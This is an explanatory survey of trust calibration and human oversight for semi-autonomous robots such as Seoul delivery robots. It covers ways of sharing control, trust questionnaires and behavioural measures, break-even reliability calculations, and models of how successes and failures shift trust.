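# Trust calibration and oversight for semi-autonomous robots

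## Semi-autonomous robots and what it means to trust them correctly

A semi-autonomous robot carries out most of a physical task itself but relies on a person to approve, watch, correct or rescue it. Examples include pavement delivery robots, household humanoids, many robot arms and driverless taxis with remote helpers. Anyone who uses such a robot has to decide how far to rely on it, and research on trust calibration is about how to match people's trust to what the robot can do. Somebody also has to be able to step in when the robot goes wrong, which is the subject of research on oversight. The two subjects belong together because people who trust a robot tend to watch it less.

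Dilly, a delivery robot that carries groceries around the Gangnam district of Seoul, shows how a robot and people can divide the work. 김 (2026), a Korean newspaper reporter, ordered from it on an icy January day for the article *9차선 건넌 배달로봇, 현관 문턱은 못 넘었다*. Dilly can cross a nine-lane road alone and steer around high kerbs and other obstacles. It could not enter the reporter's building, because that requires the tenants' consent, an agreement with the management office and a link to the front door and the lifts. So the reporter went down to the street and pressed a button on a phone to release the lock. *Baemin delivery robots set to bring food orders to Seoul apartment doorsteps* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Woowa Brothers, the company behind Dilly, hopes to start door-to-door delivery in 2027, after safety tests in pilot buildings.

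Remote operators supply the rest of the human help. One of them can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start, and the fleet covers 99.2% of its distance without intervention, as reported in The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026). The headline gives that figure as a share of journeys, but Woowa Brothers measured distance, which is a weaker claim. On a trip of 2.5 kilometres, 0.8% is 20 metres, less than the width of a nine-lane road. A robot that needed help at one big crossing on every trip could still post the same number. (In August the company also put the share of "services" without human help at 99%, which would be stronger evidence if it means whole deliveries.)

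### Ways of sharing control

Dilly's operators used to watch every robot continuously. Now the monitoring system assigns them a specific task when a robot needs help. This changes how people and robots share control, which is commonly done in four ways.

Under approval, the robot proposes an action and waits for a supervisor to approve it. If the supervisor is away, the work is delayed, but the robot does not act in the meantime. Under veto, the robot goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it, so a supervisor who looks away has in effect agreed. In an on-call arrangement, the robot works alone and calls a person when it meets something it cannot handle. Sometimes the robot only tells a person what it has done, and the person has no chance to change it.

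Engineers often grade automation on the ten-level Sheridan–Verplank scale. At level five the machine needs a person's approval to act, at level six the person has a limited time to veto the action, and higher levels give the person less and less information. The scale suits a single decision better than a whole robot. During one delivery, for example, the robot Dilly steers by itself, gets an operator's help when it is stuck, and opens its compartment only with the customer's approval.

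On-call control lets one person look after 20 robots, but that person can help only after something has recognised the trouble. In October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, drove onto a crossing against a red light and forced a city bus to brake hard, injuring nine passengers. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports that Starship Technologies, the robot's developer, blamed darkness, a lit billboard behind the traffic lights and a faulty light sensor. If that is right, the robot mistook red for green and so had no reason to ask for help. Starship says the robot did contact its support team about ten minutes after the collision, to get off the roadway.

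### Users, supervisors and bystanders

People around the same robot know very different things about it. The direct user is the person it works for, such as Dilly's customer, who knows roughly when it will arrive and how to unlock it. The supervisor is responsible for watching it and intervening. A bystander happens to be in the same place.

Scholtz, in *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (2002), made a finer list that separates the operator who adjusts or drives the robot, the mechanic who repairs it and the teammate who works beside it. Each role needs different information. Supervisors, operators and mechanics can expect a display designed for them, but bystanders get none, even though they share the robot's space and need some idea of what it will do next. More information is not always better, even for people with a display. *A Framework for Dynamic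 Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025), which draws on interviews with 16 people experienced in working with robots, rejects the common assumption that a person should know everything at all times, because what they need to know changes with the task, the surroundings and who is doing what.

Some good street-level evidence about bystanders comes from *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2026), a study in which the researchers spent a week in each of two Seoul districts walking alongside commercial delivery robots. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely gave way themselves and instead sounded a car horn or played a recorded request to pass. In the busier district, where the robots stood about knee-high among commuters who were looking ahead or talking on their phones, near-collisions were frequent. In the quieter district, passers-by opened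 the food compartments of parked robots. The findings are partial, since the paper mainly introduces a research method, but they suggest that neither district had settled manners for dealing with robots.

Bystanders also end up rescuing robots. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* describes a man in Los Angeles who found a delivery robot face down on the pavement and set it back on its wheels. It was not the first he had righted. The robot could do most things alone, but it could not get itself upright, and a remote operator could not have done so without someone there to help.

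### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean what a person expects, what a person does, or a judgement of the thing trusted. Here, each meaning has its own term. Trust is a person's expectation that the robot will do what is needed in a situation where failure would have bad consequences. Trustworthiness is a property of the robot, the degree to which it deserves reliance in a given task and setting. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the robot act, looking away or following its lead.

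The distinction between trust and reliance comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that supplies much of the field's vocabulary. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and other factors can affect what the person then does. An overworked person may hand a job to a robot they only half trust, while someone who trusts the robot completely may still do the job by hand because setting up the machine would take longer. Researchers therefore can't tell how much a person trusts a robot just from seeing them rely on it.

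Trustworthiness depends on context. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) defines it as how far a robot's body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance, and includes bystanders as well as users. By that definition, a robot could be trustworthy for its trained operator but not for a child on the same pavement.

*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) sets out the sociological case against the idea that people trust robots at all. Trust between people is mutual, can end in betrayal, means deferring to the other's judgement, and entitles each side to make demands. A robot can disappoint its user but cannot betray anyone, so a sociologist might say that the user merely relies on it. This distinction matters little for calibration, because an expectation about a robot can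 be too high or too low whether we call it trust or reliance. But the sociologists are right to consider the institutions that build and deploy robots, which most robot studies leave out, because a resident who is wary of Dilly may really be wary of the company that sent it.

Lee and See find that people base their trust on three kinds of information. Performance is the record of what the machine has done. Process is how it works, and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers meant it for. A Dilly customer whose groceries have arrived intact for a year has plenty of information about performance but probably very little about process. In Lee and See's account, trust based on only one kind of information is fragile, while trust based on several can survive a failure.

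### Misuse and disuse

People can rely on automation too much, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, or neglect automation that would have helped, which they called disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) starts from the finding that human operators often do both, so misuse and disuse are not only failings of two different kinds of people.

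False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignored how rare the real problem was. Suppose a robot needs help on 5 trips in 1,000, and its alarm catches 95% of those but also goes off on 5% of the trips that are fine. Over 1,000 trips, that makes about 5 real alarms and 50 false ones. Because the alarm is wrong about ten times out of eleven, a supervisor may understandably learn to ignore it.

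The same paper uses a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard for the effect on the people involved. The operator is then left with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so when a supervisor misses a fault, the cause may be how someone else designed the job.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's reliability. Overtrust is trust above that level, and it tends to lead to misuse. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below that level, and it tends to lead to disuse.

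A person's trust in a robot can be right on average but wrong for every task. For example, a kitchen robot might put away plastic cups safely 99% of the time and wine glasses 81% of the time, for an overall rate of 90% if it handles equal numbers of each. An owner who expects 90% for both will watch the cups too closely and the glasses too little, even though the robot breaks about one glass in five. This owner's trust has poor resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in reliability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the robot can do produces little or no change in trust.

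Trust has high functional specificity when a person trusts or doubts particular functions of the robot, such as its grip or route planning, rather than the whole machine. It has high temporal specificity when it also changes with circumstances from moment to moment. The Tallinn crash shows why that is hard to achieve. Robots had passed the same junction more than 4,000 times, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026). To trust the robot correctly, a person would have had to know that darkness and a bright billboard made this crossing different from the others.

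A tendency to trust is different from overtrust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. The result surprised researchers. Lee and See speculate that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to each situation.

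### Break-even reliability

Calibrated trust alone does not settle whether to rely on the robot. A 90% success rate is excellent for some jobs and far too low for others, depending on the benefit of success and the harm of failure.

Take doing the task oneself as the zero point. Let G be the gain when the robot succeeds, L the loss when it fails, and p its success rate. On average, letting the robot act is worth pG − (1 − p)L. That is above zero when pG is larger than (1 − p)L, and rearranging gives

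p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability. If a robot saves its owner 3 minutes when it puts the dishes away and loses them 27 minutes when it breaks one, the break-even reliability is 27/30, or 90%. On average, the owner gains a minute and a half per attempt at a 95% success rate and loses a minute and a half at 85%.

An error of trust therefore leads to a wrong choice only when the owner's estimate of the robot's success rate and the true rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An owner who believes the robot succeeds 99% of the time, when the true rate is 92%, overtrusts it but is still right to let it work. An owner who believes 91% when the true rate is 89% has a much more accurate estimate but is wrong to let it work.

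Oversight also affects how reliable a robot must be to be worth using. Suppose the owner spends 1 minute per attempt watching the robot and steps in early enough to cut the average loss per failure from 27 minutes to 7. A success now saves 2 minutes and a failure loses 8, so the threshold drops to 80%. But if watching takes 3 minutes, even a perfect robot only breaks even. Much of the argument about how closely to supervise robots is about how long watching takes and how much loss it prevents.

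### Why a physical robot is different

The same formula applies to software that only gives advice, but the losses usually differ because a person can ignore bad advice. By the time anyone notices a robot's mistake, the robot has already acted, and often nobody can undo the result.

It can also injure people. The newest Dilly weighs just under 100 kilograms and can reach 15 kilometres an hour, according to The Korea Times' *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (2026). That is about the kinetic energy of a 70-kilogram adult running at 18 kilometres an hour. Korean certification rules limit robots above 100 kilograms to 10 kilometres an hour, which applied to the heavier previous model. When L includes broken bones, the break-even reliability is very close to 100%. One bad crossing in 4,000 is a success rate of 99.975%, which is enough only if the harm from a crash is less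 than about 4,000 times the benefit of a safe crossing. If a safe crossing saves a courier one minute, the harm would have to be less than the loss of about 67 hours of work. Injuring nine passengers is surely worse than that. A single crash is weak evidence of the true rate, but the calculation shows why a long run of uneventful trips offers little reassurance. Pagliarani and colleagues similarly argue that one unexplained lunge or spike of force may outweigh many normal trials when evaluating a robot.

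Robots can also harm people who never chose to use them. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, reports on a cyclist who suffered a broken shoulder and a head injury when a delivery robot hit his bike, and on the trouble the machines cause for wheelchair users. The user's own calculation leaves out these harms. If a failure that takes 27 minutes of the owner's time also takes 270 minutes of a neighbour's, the threshold for the two together is 297/300, or 99%. An owner who relies on the robot when it is 95% likely to succeed is then acting sensibly by their own reckoning but imposing a loss on the neighbour.

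## How trust in a robot is measured

To find out whether someone overtrusts a robot, researchers need to compare how often the person expects it to succeed with how often it does. They can count the robot's successes, but they have to measure the person's expectation indirectly, either by asking about their trust or by inferring it from their behavior. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found 30 kinds of measure in use, and these do not always give consistent results.

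### Questionnaires

In 1989 Muir wrote four questions for operators of automatic industrial controllers, to be answered on a scale from 1 to 10. One is "To what extent can you count on the system to do its job?" The others cover how predictable the system is from moment to moment, how much faith the person has that it will cope in future, and how much they trust it overall. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* gives the full wording. A later study of a table-clearing robot used the same questions. They are quick to answer, but they treat the machine as a whole, so someone who trusts a robot with cups but not with wine glasses cannot express that. They also don't cover whether the person thinks the robot, or the company behind it, means well.

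Jian, Bisantz and Drury's trust scale, from 2000, is the one that researchers cite most. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". However, the original paper doesn't define trust, or test whether the scale gives consistent results (reliability) or measures what it is supposed to (validity). The page *Trust in Automation* (2025) in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, credits the scale with 6 of 13 marks of good practice. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues also found, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, that it skews answers towards the favourable end.

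Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so many researchers reverse the five unfavourable ratings and average all 12. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested that assumption on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work. The answers fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, much better than one. A single average can therefore hide very different attitudes. Someone who is both confident in the robot and wary of it, and gives every statement a 6, scores 4.3 after the reversal, close to the 4.0 of someone with no opinion who gives every statement a 4. The first person might use the robot while watching it closely, which could be the right thing to do.

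Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, designed for robots, separates trust in a robot's performance from moral trust. The 2021 version has 16 words, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). Eight are about performance, including "reliable", "consistent" and "skilled", and eight are about moral trust, including "sincere", "ethical" and "respectable". People can answer "Does Not Fit" if a word makes no sense for the robot, and the database's scoring instructions treat that answer as missing. People therefore don't have to rate the sincerity of a robot arm, but the moral score comes only from those who think a robot can have morals, so a high score may describe a small and unusual group.

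Researchers cannot compare scores on these scales directly with a success rate, because a 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular percentage. Schaefer's questionnaire for robots comes closer, because it has people estimate what percentage of the time the robot will "function successfully", "have errors" and so on, but the full 40-item score mixes success with qualities such as friendliness. For calibration, a plain question about one task in one setting is better, such as how many times out of 100 the robot will clear this room without breaking anything. Such a question covers only part of what Lee and See mean by trust, and Kohn and colleagues warn against using estimates of competence as the only measure of trust.

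### Behaviour

The intervention rate is the share of attempts in which a person stops the robot, corrects it or takes over. It is easy to record and doesn't interrupt the task, but it doesn't show whether the interventions were needed. Suppose a robot would fail in 20 of 100 attempts, and two supervisors each step in 20 times. One steps in on all 20 failures, while the other steps in on 4 of them and on 16 of the 80 attempts that would have succeeded, which is no better than intervening at random. Researchers therefore need separate intervention rates for attempts that would have failed and attempts that would have succeeded. These are hard to measure outside a simulation, because once a person takes over, nobody sees what the robot would have done.

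Researchers can use an eye tracker to record how often and for how long someone looks at the robot. They usually interpret more looking as less trust. They can also measure how often people check the robot's work when each check carries a penalty. Some experimenters impose a 30-second penalty per check, because checks without a penalty reveal little about trust.

According to Kohn and colleagues, handing over a task that one could do oneself is a strong indication of trust, because the person gives up control by choice. It is especially informative when failure would have serious consequences. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that measures this kind of reliance on a continuous scale. A player sorts shapes on a conveyor belt and can pass any share of the work to a simulated robot called Otto, which sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its shapes in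 time, depending on the round. The belt speed is set so that each player can sort 80% of the shapes alone, which gives everyone a similar need for help. Every 20 shapes, the game pauses and the player rates their trust in Otto and in themselves. The design lets researchers compare trust, reliance and ability, but no results had been published when the paper described it.

Trust also changes during a session, and a questionnaire at the end misses this. In one method, people press a button to report whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since the last report. In another, researchers ask the same question repeatedly and take the area under the curve of the answers. Suppose a user expects the robot to succeed 90% of the time during the first half hour, then sees a bad failure and expects 50% during the second. The average over the hour is 70%, but a questionnaire at the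 end would record only the 50%. The button method has no fixed starting point, so it shows the direction of change but not whether the user trusts the robot too much.

### Computing calibration

Let t be the success rate a person expects in a given setting, r the robot's true success rate there, and w the share of the robot's work done in that setting. The error by setting is

e = t − r,

which is positive for overtrust and negative for undertrust. The average error is the sum of w × e over all settings. Because overtrust in one place can cancel undertrust in another, researchers also need the average size of the error, which is the sum of w × |e|, where |e| is the error without its sign.

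A robot might succeed 95% of the time in tidy rooms and 65% in cluttered ones, and do half its tasks in each. A user who expects 80% everywhere is 15 points too low in tidy rooms and 15 too high in cluttered ones. The user's average error is ½(−15) + ½(15) = 0, but the average size of the error is 15 points.

Resolution can be expressed as a slope, the difference in expectation between the two rooms divided by the true difference of 30 points. A slope of 1 is ideal, and 0 means that the user doesn't distinguish between the rooms at all. Here are five possible users of the same robot:

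| Expects in tidy / cluttered rooms | Error by setting | Average error | Average size of error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | −15 / +15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 81% / 79% | −14 / +14 | 0 | 14 | 0.07 |
| 90% / 70% | −5 / +5 | 0 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 85% / 55% | −10 / −10 | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| 100% / 40% | +5 / −25 | −10 | 15 | 2 |

The user in the fourth row has perfect resolution but undertrusts the robot in every room. The user in the last row notices the difference between rooms but overreacts to it, so their trust is as far off on average as that of someone who notices no difference.

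These errors matter when they lead to bad decisions. Suppose a success saves 5 minutes and a failure wastes 15, so the break-even reliability is 75%. The user who expects 80% lets the robot work in both rooms. The robot saves an average of 4 minutes per job in the tidy room and wastes 2 in the cluttered one, for an overall saving of 1 minute per job. Using it only in the tidy room would save an average of 2 minutes per job, counting the jobs done by hand as zero. The user therefore loses half of the possible benefit, even though their average error is zero.

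Most published research uses cruder methods. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 studies in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* and found that researchers most often compare trust in a reliable system with trust in an unreliable one. If the reliable system gets higher ratings, they count trust as calibrated. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this test is only relative, so people might still overtrust both systems. Other researchers correlate trust with reliability, which has a similar flaw. In the table, every user except the first has a perfect correlation of 1, including the one who expects 81% and 79%.

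Eighteen of the papers instead measured how far people's behaviour departed from the ideal. In one, Jensen and colleagues had people look for dangerous vehicles in images and let them delegate some of the images to an automated aid. The researchers could calculate how many images a participant should delegate from the aid's reliability and the scoring rules. In one condition, delegating 18 counted as overtrust and 10 as undertrust. This method gives a real standard of correctness, but someone might delegate 18 images because they are tired, not because they trust the aid.

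Each of these calculations requires an accurate estimate of the robot's true success rate, which takes many trials. If a robot succeeds in 13 of 20 attempts in cluttered rooms, the estimate is 65%, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so a user who expects 80% could easily be right. After 400 attempts, the margin is about 5 points. Experimenters often avoid the problem by setting the success rate themselves, sometimes by having a hidden person control the robot.

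### Stated trust and what people do

Researchers have often used reliance as a stand-in for trust. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used or agreed with automation. The average was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Stated trust therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If both follow a bell curve, a person with above-average trust has about a 55% chance of relying on the machine more than average, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

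The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from experiments by Muir and Moray, who concluded that operators used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted. But that figure was based on only six people, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in nine. Another correlation from the same work, also based on six people, was −0.16.

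Trust is more closely linked to how much people watch the automation. In the studies that tracked eye movements, people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less (average correlation −0.31). This supports the worry that trust weakens oversight, but the average comes from only three correlations, two of them from the same 35 people.

Trust can affect behaviour even when the correlation between the two across people is weak. People differ in many other ways, so knowing who trusts a machine most is little help in predicting who will use it most. When the machine becomes more reliable, trust and reliance usually both rise, but Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that trust ratings rise twice as fast as reliance. A designer who looked only at the ratings would overestimate how much an improvement had changed people's behaviour.

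Most of this evidence comes from decision aids and control rooms, and the few results from robots are no more consistent. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), participants rated their trust during the task and filled in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust afterwards. The two measures correlated at 0.40 for participants working with a robot, and did not correlate significantly for those working with an AI program or a person. When two sets of ratings by the same people agree this weakly, there is little reason to expect behaviour to match either one closely.

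Self-confidence is one of the better-supported reasons for the gap. Lee and Moray proposed that operators use automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the job. A skilled cook may trust a kitchen robot and still chop the onions, while a beginner who trusts it less may let it do the chopping. Patton's own experiments, on simulated warehouse management and on detecting hostile ships, fit this account, since people whose trust was high relative to their self-confidence used automation more.

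In Patton's third experiment, perceived workload also influenced how much people used the automation, but the wider evidence on workload is mixed. One study in the review found that people under a heavier workload looked at the automation less even though their trust in it had fallen. An observer who took less watching as a sign of more trust would have wrongly concluded that their trust had risen.

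Trust can only guide a choice when people have a real alternative, and sometimes they have none. A resident who cannot lift a heavy box will use the robot whatever they think of it, and people who followed a robot in a staged evacuation may have had no better plan.

Politeness can distort trust ratings. Participants may rate a robot generously when its makers are in the room, and a robot with pleasant manners may get higher ratings than its performance warrants. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), trust ratings mainly followed the quality and emotional tone of the conversation, not success at the task. The researchers tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations may be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with any study that gives a robot a friendlier voice and reports higher trust.

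### Physiological measures

Signals from the body might help where ratings are biased and behaviour has many causes. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* argues that brain responses might distinguish people who rely on a machine equally but trust it differently. Researchers have also used heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance goes with higher trust.

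Sweating is hard to interpret as a sign of distrust because people also sweat when they are working hard or afraid of being hurt. Kohn and colleagues classify skin conductance and heart rate as measures of both trust and perceived risk, and conclude that researchers have made little use of brain measurements so far. Near a heavy robot arm, a racing heart could mean that someone distrusts the arm or just that they know it could hurt them. For now, these signals can add detail to other measures but cannot replace them. Eye tracking is more useful because a supervisor's attention matters for safety whether or not it reflects trust.

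### Calibration or the level of trust?

Many studies still report only that some feature raised or lowered trust. Wischnewski and colleagues left such studies out of their review because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is good without knowing what the system can do. For example, raising users' trust from 60% to 80% makes it less accurate if the robot works 65% of the time, but more accurate if the robot works 95% of the time.

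In *How Much Trust is Enough*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) suggest that, as a compromise, researchers aim for moderate-to-high trust and treat "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign. They surveyed 938 people about facial recognition for policing and for payments. Their cut-offs are easy to use, but they are based only on people's answers, without any measure of how well either system works. An answer of "I mostly trust it" would show far too much trust if a robot failed at a third of its tasks.

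There are also objections to making calibration the goal. Patton argues that calibration matters less if trust is so weakly related to reliance, and that the better reason to calibrate trust is to spare people the stress of depending on a machine they doubt. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, object that the focus on calibration neglects the relationship between people and increasingly capable machines. Someone's belief that a robot is sincere also can't be checked against a success rate.

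These objections are good reasons to measure more than calibration, but the level of trust is still not enough as a result on its own. Researchers studying overtrust need to report the robot's success rate in each setting and what people expected there. They should report reliance separately, since a user with accurate expectations may still fail to step in. The largest gap is in the settings researchers have studied. All 96 studies in Wischnewski and colleagues' review took place online or in a laboratory, where experimenters usually chose how reliable the machine would be. In a home, the owner has to judge the robot's reliability from what it happens to get right or wrong.

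## How a robot's successes and failures change trust

People who live or work with a robot learn how reliable it is mainly by seeing it succeed and fail. Each result raises or lowers their trust, which may have been far too high or too low to begin with.

### Trust before the first use

People form expectations of a robot before it has done anything for them, based on its looks, its reputation and their own readiness to trust machines. A bad reputation can keep a robot out of use. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes SWORD, a combat robot that went to Iraq in 2007 in working order. Soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe. Other military robots stayed in their boxes because they had a bad reputation or looked too complicated.

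A plausible story can make people more willing to trust a robot. In an experiment by Booth and colleagues, which Wagner describes in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a robot tried to get students to let it through a secure door. When it had an excuse for being there, 80% opened the door despite a recent security warning. In 15 cases, students said afterwards that they had considered that the robot might have a bomb, but in 13 of those they let it in. Some of them may just have been polite, since holding a door open takes little trust if people don't think about the risk for long.

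Hancock and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies to find out which influences on trust matter most. Ten of the studies correlated people's trust with another factor, and 11 were experiments that changed a factor and compared trust between groups. For the experiments, they used d, the difference between two groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations.

| Influence on trust | Average correlation | Average d in experiments |
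|---|---|---|
| The robot's performance, such as its failure rate | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The robot's other attributes, such as its looks and personality | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| The environment, such as the team and the task | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 |

If trust follows a bell curve, a d of 0.71 means there is about a 69% chance that a random person with the better-performing robot trusts it more than a random person with the worse robot trusts theirs. The chance would be 50% if performance made no difference.

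The two columns agree for performance, because a d of 0.71 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.33. They disagree for the robot's other attributes, where a d of 0.47 is equivalent to about 0.23 but the correlational studies found 0.03. Experimenters can make two robots look as different as they like, which may be why appearance matters more in experiments. The experimental averages for performance and for the person come from only two studies each. Of the two on the person, one found no effect and the other found a large negative one (−0.88). Almost all the studies measured trust only once, after people had dealt with the robot, so they are a poor guide to how trust starts or changes.

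Hancock and colleagues updated the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), keeping the same three categories of robot, person and context. According to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), the update again found that the robot matters more than the person, but it added two personal factors that predict trust: how well people expect the robot to perform and how satisfied they are with their interactions with it. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, gives the updated correlations as 0.60 for the robot's performance, 0.45 for its other attributes, and between 0.17 and 0.27 for factors related to the person, the team or the task. Performance still has the highest correlation, as it did in 2011, but the robot's other attributes have moved from last place to second. These numbers are second-hand and need checking, since Kalluri gives the size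 of the analysis as 69 studies in one place and 142 in another.

### Counting successes and failures

A simple model of how experience changes trust works by counting. It represents a person's opinion of the robot as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible the person finds each possible success rate from 0 to 1. Two numbers set the shape of the curve. One of them, a, goes up with each success, and the other, b, goes up with each failure. Trust is the average of the curve:

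trust = a / (a + b).

Suppose a new owner starts with a = 2 and b = 2, so trust is 2/4, or 0.50. Eight successes, each with a weight of 1, raise a to 10 and trust to 10/12, or 0.83. Then the robot breaks a glass. If a failure has a weight of 3, b rises to 5 and trust falls to 10/15, or 0.67. The robot needs fifteen more successes to bring trust back to 25/30, or 0.83.

The higher the trust, the more successes it takes to make up for a failure. Keeping trust at a level T takes T/(1 − T) successes for each unit of failure weight. At a trust level of 0.83, that is about 5 successes, so a failure with a weight of 3 takes about 15 successes to offset. At 0.95 it is 19, so the same failure takes 57.

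The starting values also determine how firmly a person holds their first opinion. Someone who starts with a = 20 and b = 20 also has a trust of 0.50, but eight successes raise it only to 28/48, or 0.58. A person's disposition and the robot's reputation can therefore keep affecting trust long after the robot has begun to build its own record.

If failures weigh more than successes, trust never becomes accurate. With a true success rate p and a failure weight w, trust settles in the long run at

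p / (p + w(1 − p)).

If an owner gives each failure three times the weight of a success, their trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 75%. That is 15 points too low, however long they live with the robot. The break-even reliability, above which the robot is worth using, already takes into account that a failure may do more harm than a success does good, so giving failures extra weight for that reason counts the harm twice. If the break-even reliability is 80%, the owner will stop using a robot that is worth using. Extra weight makes more sense if a failure could mean that a part has broken, because the robot's earlier successes are then a poor guide to what it will do next.

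People seem to react more strongly to failures than to successes, but how much more is uncertain, and the weight of 3 is only an illustration. Kalluri credits the 2021 meta-analysis with a ratio of about 1.50 between trust lost through failures and trust gained through successes. The published summary of that analysis gives no such ratio, and averaging how strongly trust is associated with various factors would not normally produce one, so it would be unwise to build 1.50 into a model. The ratio also depends on whether it describes single events or a whole period of use. In Kalluri's own simulation of human-robot teams, the ratio over whole runs was between 0.07 and 0.55, which Kalluri attributes to trust repair throughout the runs.

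Experiments with extreme differences in reliability also can't show whether a failure affects trust more than a success does. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, 32 people worked with a robot that loosened rusty screws. Their average trust rating was 6.0 after a series in which it always succeeded and 2.69 after a series in which it always failed. The difference would be large whether a failure affected trust as much as a success or three times as much.

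### Early and late failures

In the counting model, the order of events does not affect the final level of trust. If the robot breaks the glass on its first attempt, trust falls to 2/7 (0.29), and eight successes then raise it to 10/15 (0.67), the same level as when the failure came last.

But trust averaged over the nine attempts is 0.52 when the failure comes first and 0.74 when it comes last. This matters because people act on their trust along the way. An owner whose trust has dropped to 0.29 may stop using the robot and never see the eight successes. Undertrust can therefore last, while overtrust tends to correct itself because people who keep using the robot keep seeing it fail.

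In experiments by Desai and colleagues, people supervised a mobile robot that could steer itself, took over from it when they chose, and reported changes in their trust during the run. When the robot became unreliable early on, their trust fell, but a questionnaire at the end of the run did not show the drop.

A late failure can also lower trust sharply. The simple model captures this less well because each result has less influence as the record grows. After the fifteen successes that restored trust to 0.83, a second broken glass lowers it only to 25/33, or 0.76. Yet people sometimes care most about what the robot has just done. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a staged fire alarm in which volunteers overlooked a robot's bad guidance from shortly before the alarm, and questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during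 the alarm. This suggests that recent failures matter more but does not prove it, because the later errors were also more relevant to getting out safely.

The model can account for this if old evidence fades, for example if a and b both shrink by 10% before each new result. The same nine results then leave trust at 0.76 if the failure came first and 0.61 if it came last. An early failure still lowers trust for more of the session, but a late one lowers final trust more. Conflicting findings about whether early or late failures are worse may therefore both be right, depending on when researchers measured trust.

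### The evacuation experiment

Unlike Desai's supervisors, a person escaping from a fire behind a robot guide cannot take over the robot's controls. They have to decide whether to follow it, often without having met it before. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, studied this decision in a virtual maze that looked like an office. People recruited online had to find the exit in two rounds and could choose a robot guide before each. One robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, another wandered and took about 90, and another led people to a corner with no exit and stopped. In one experiment participants earned a bonus for getting out quickly, and in the other their survival in the game depended on it.

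Self-reported trust dropped by 53% when the robot performed poorly. Trust also had a correlation of 0.745 with the decision to use the robot, far above the average of 0.15 that Patton found between trust ratings and reliance. This is partly because the researchers asked people whether they had trusted the robot when making that decision, and counted only whether they said yes.

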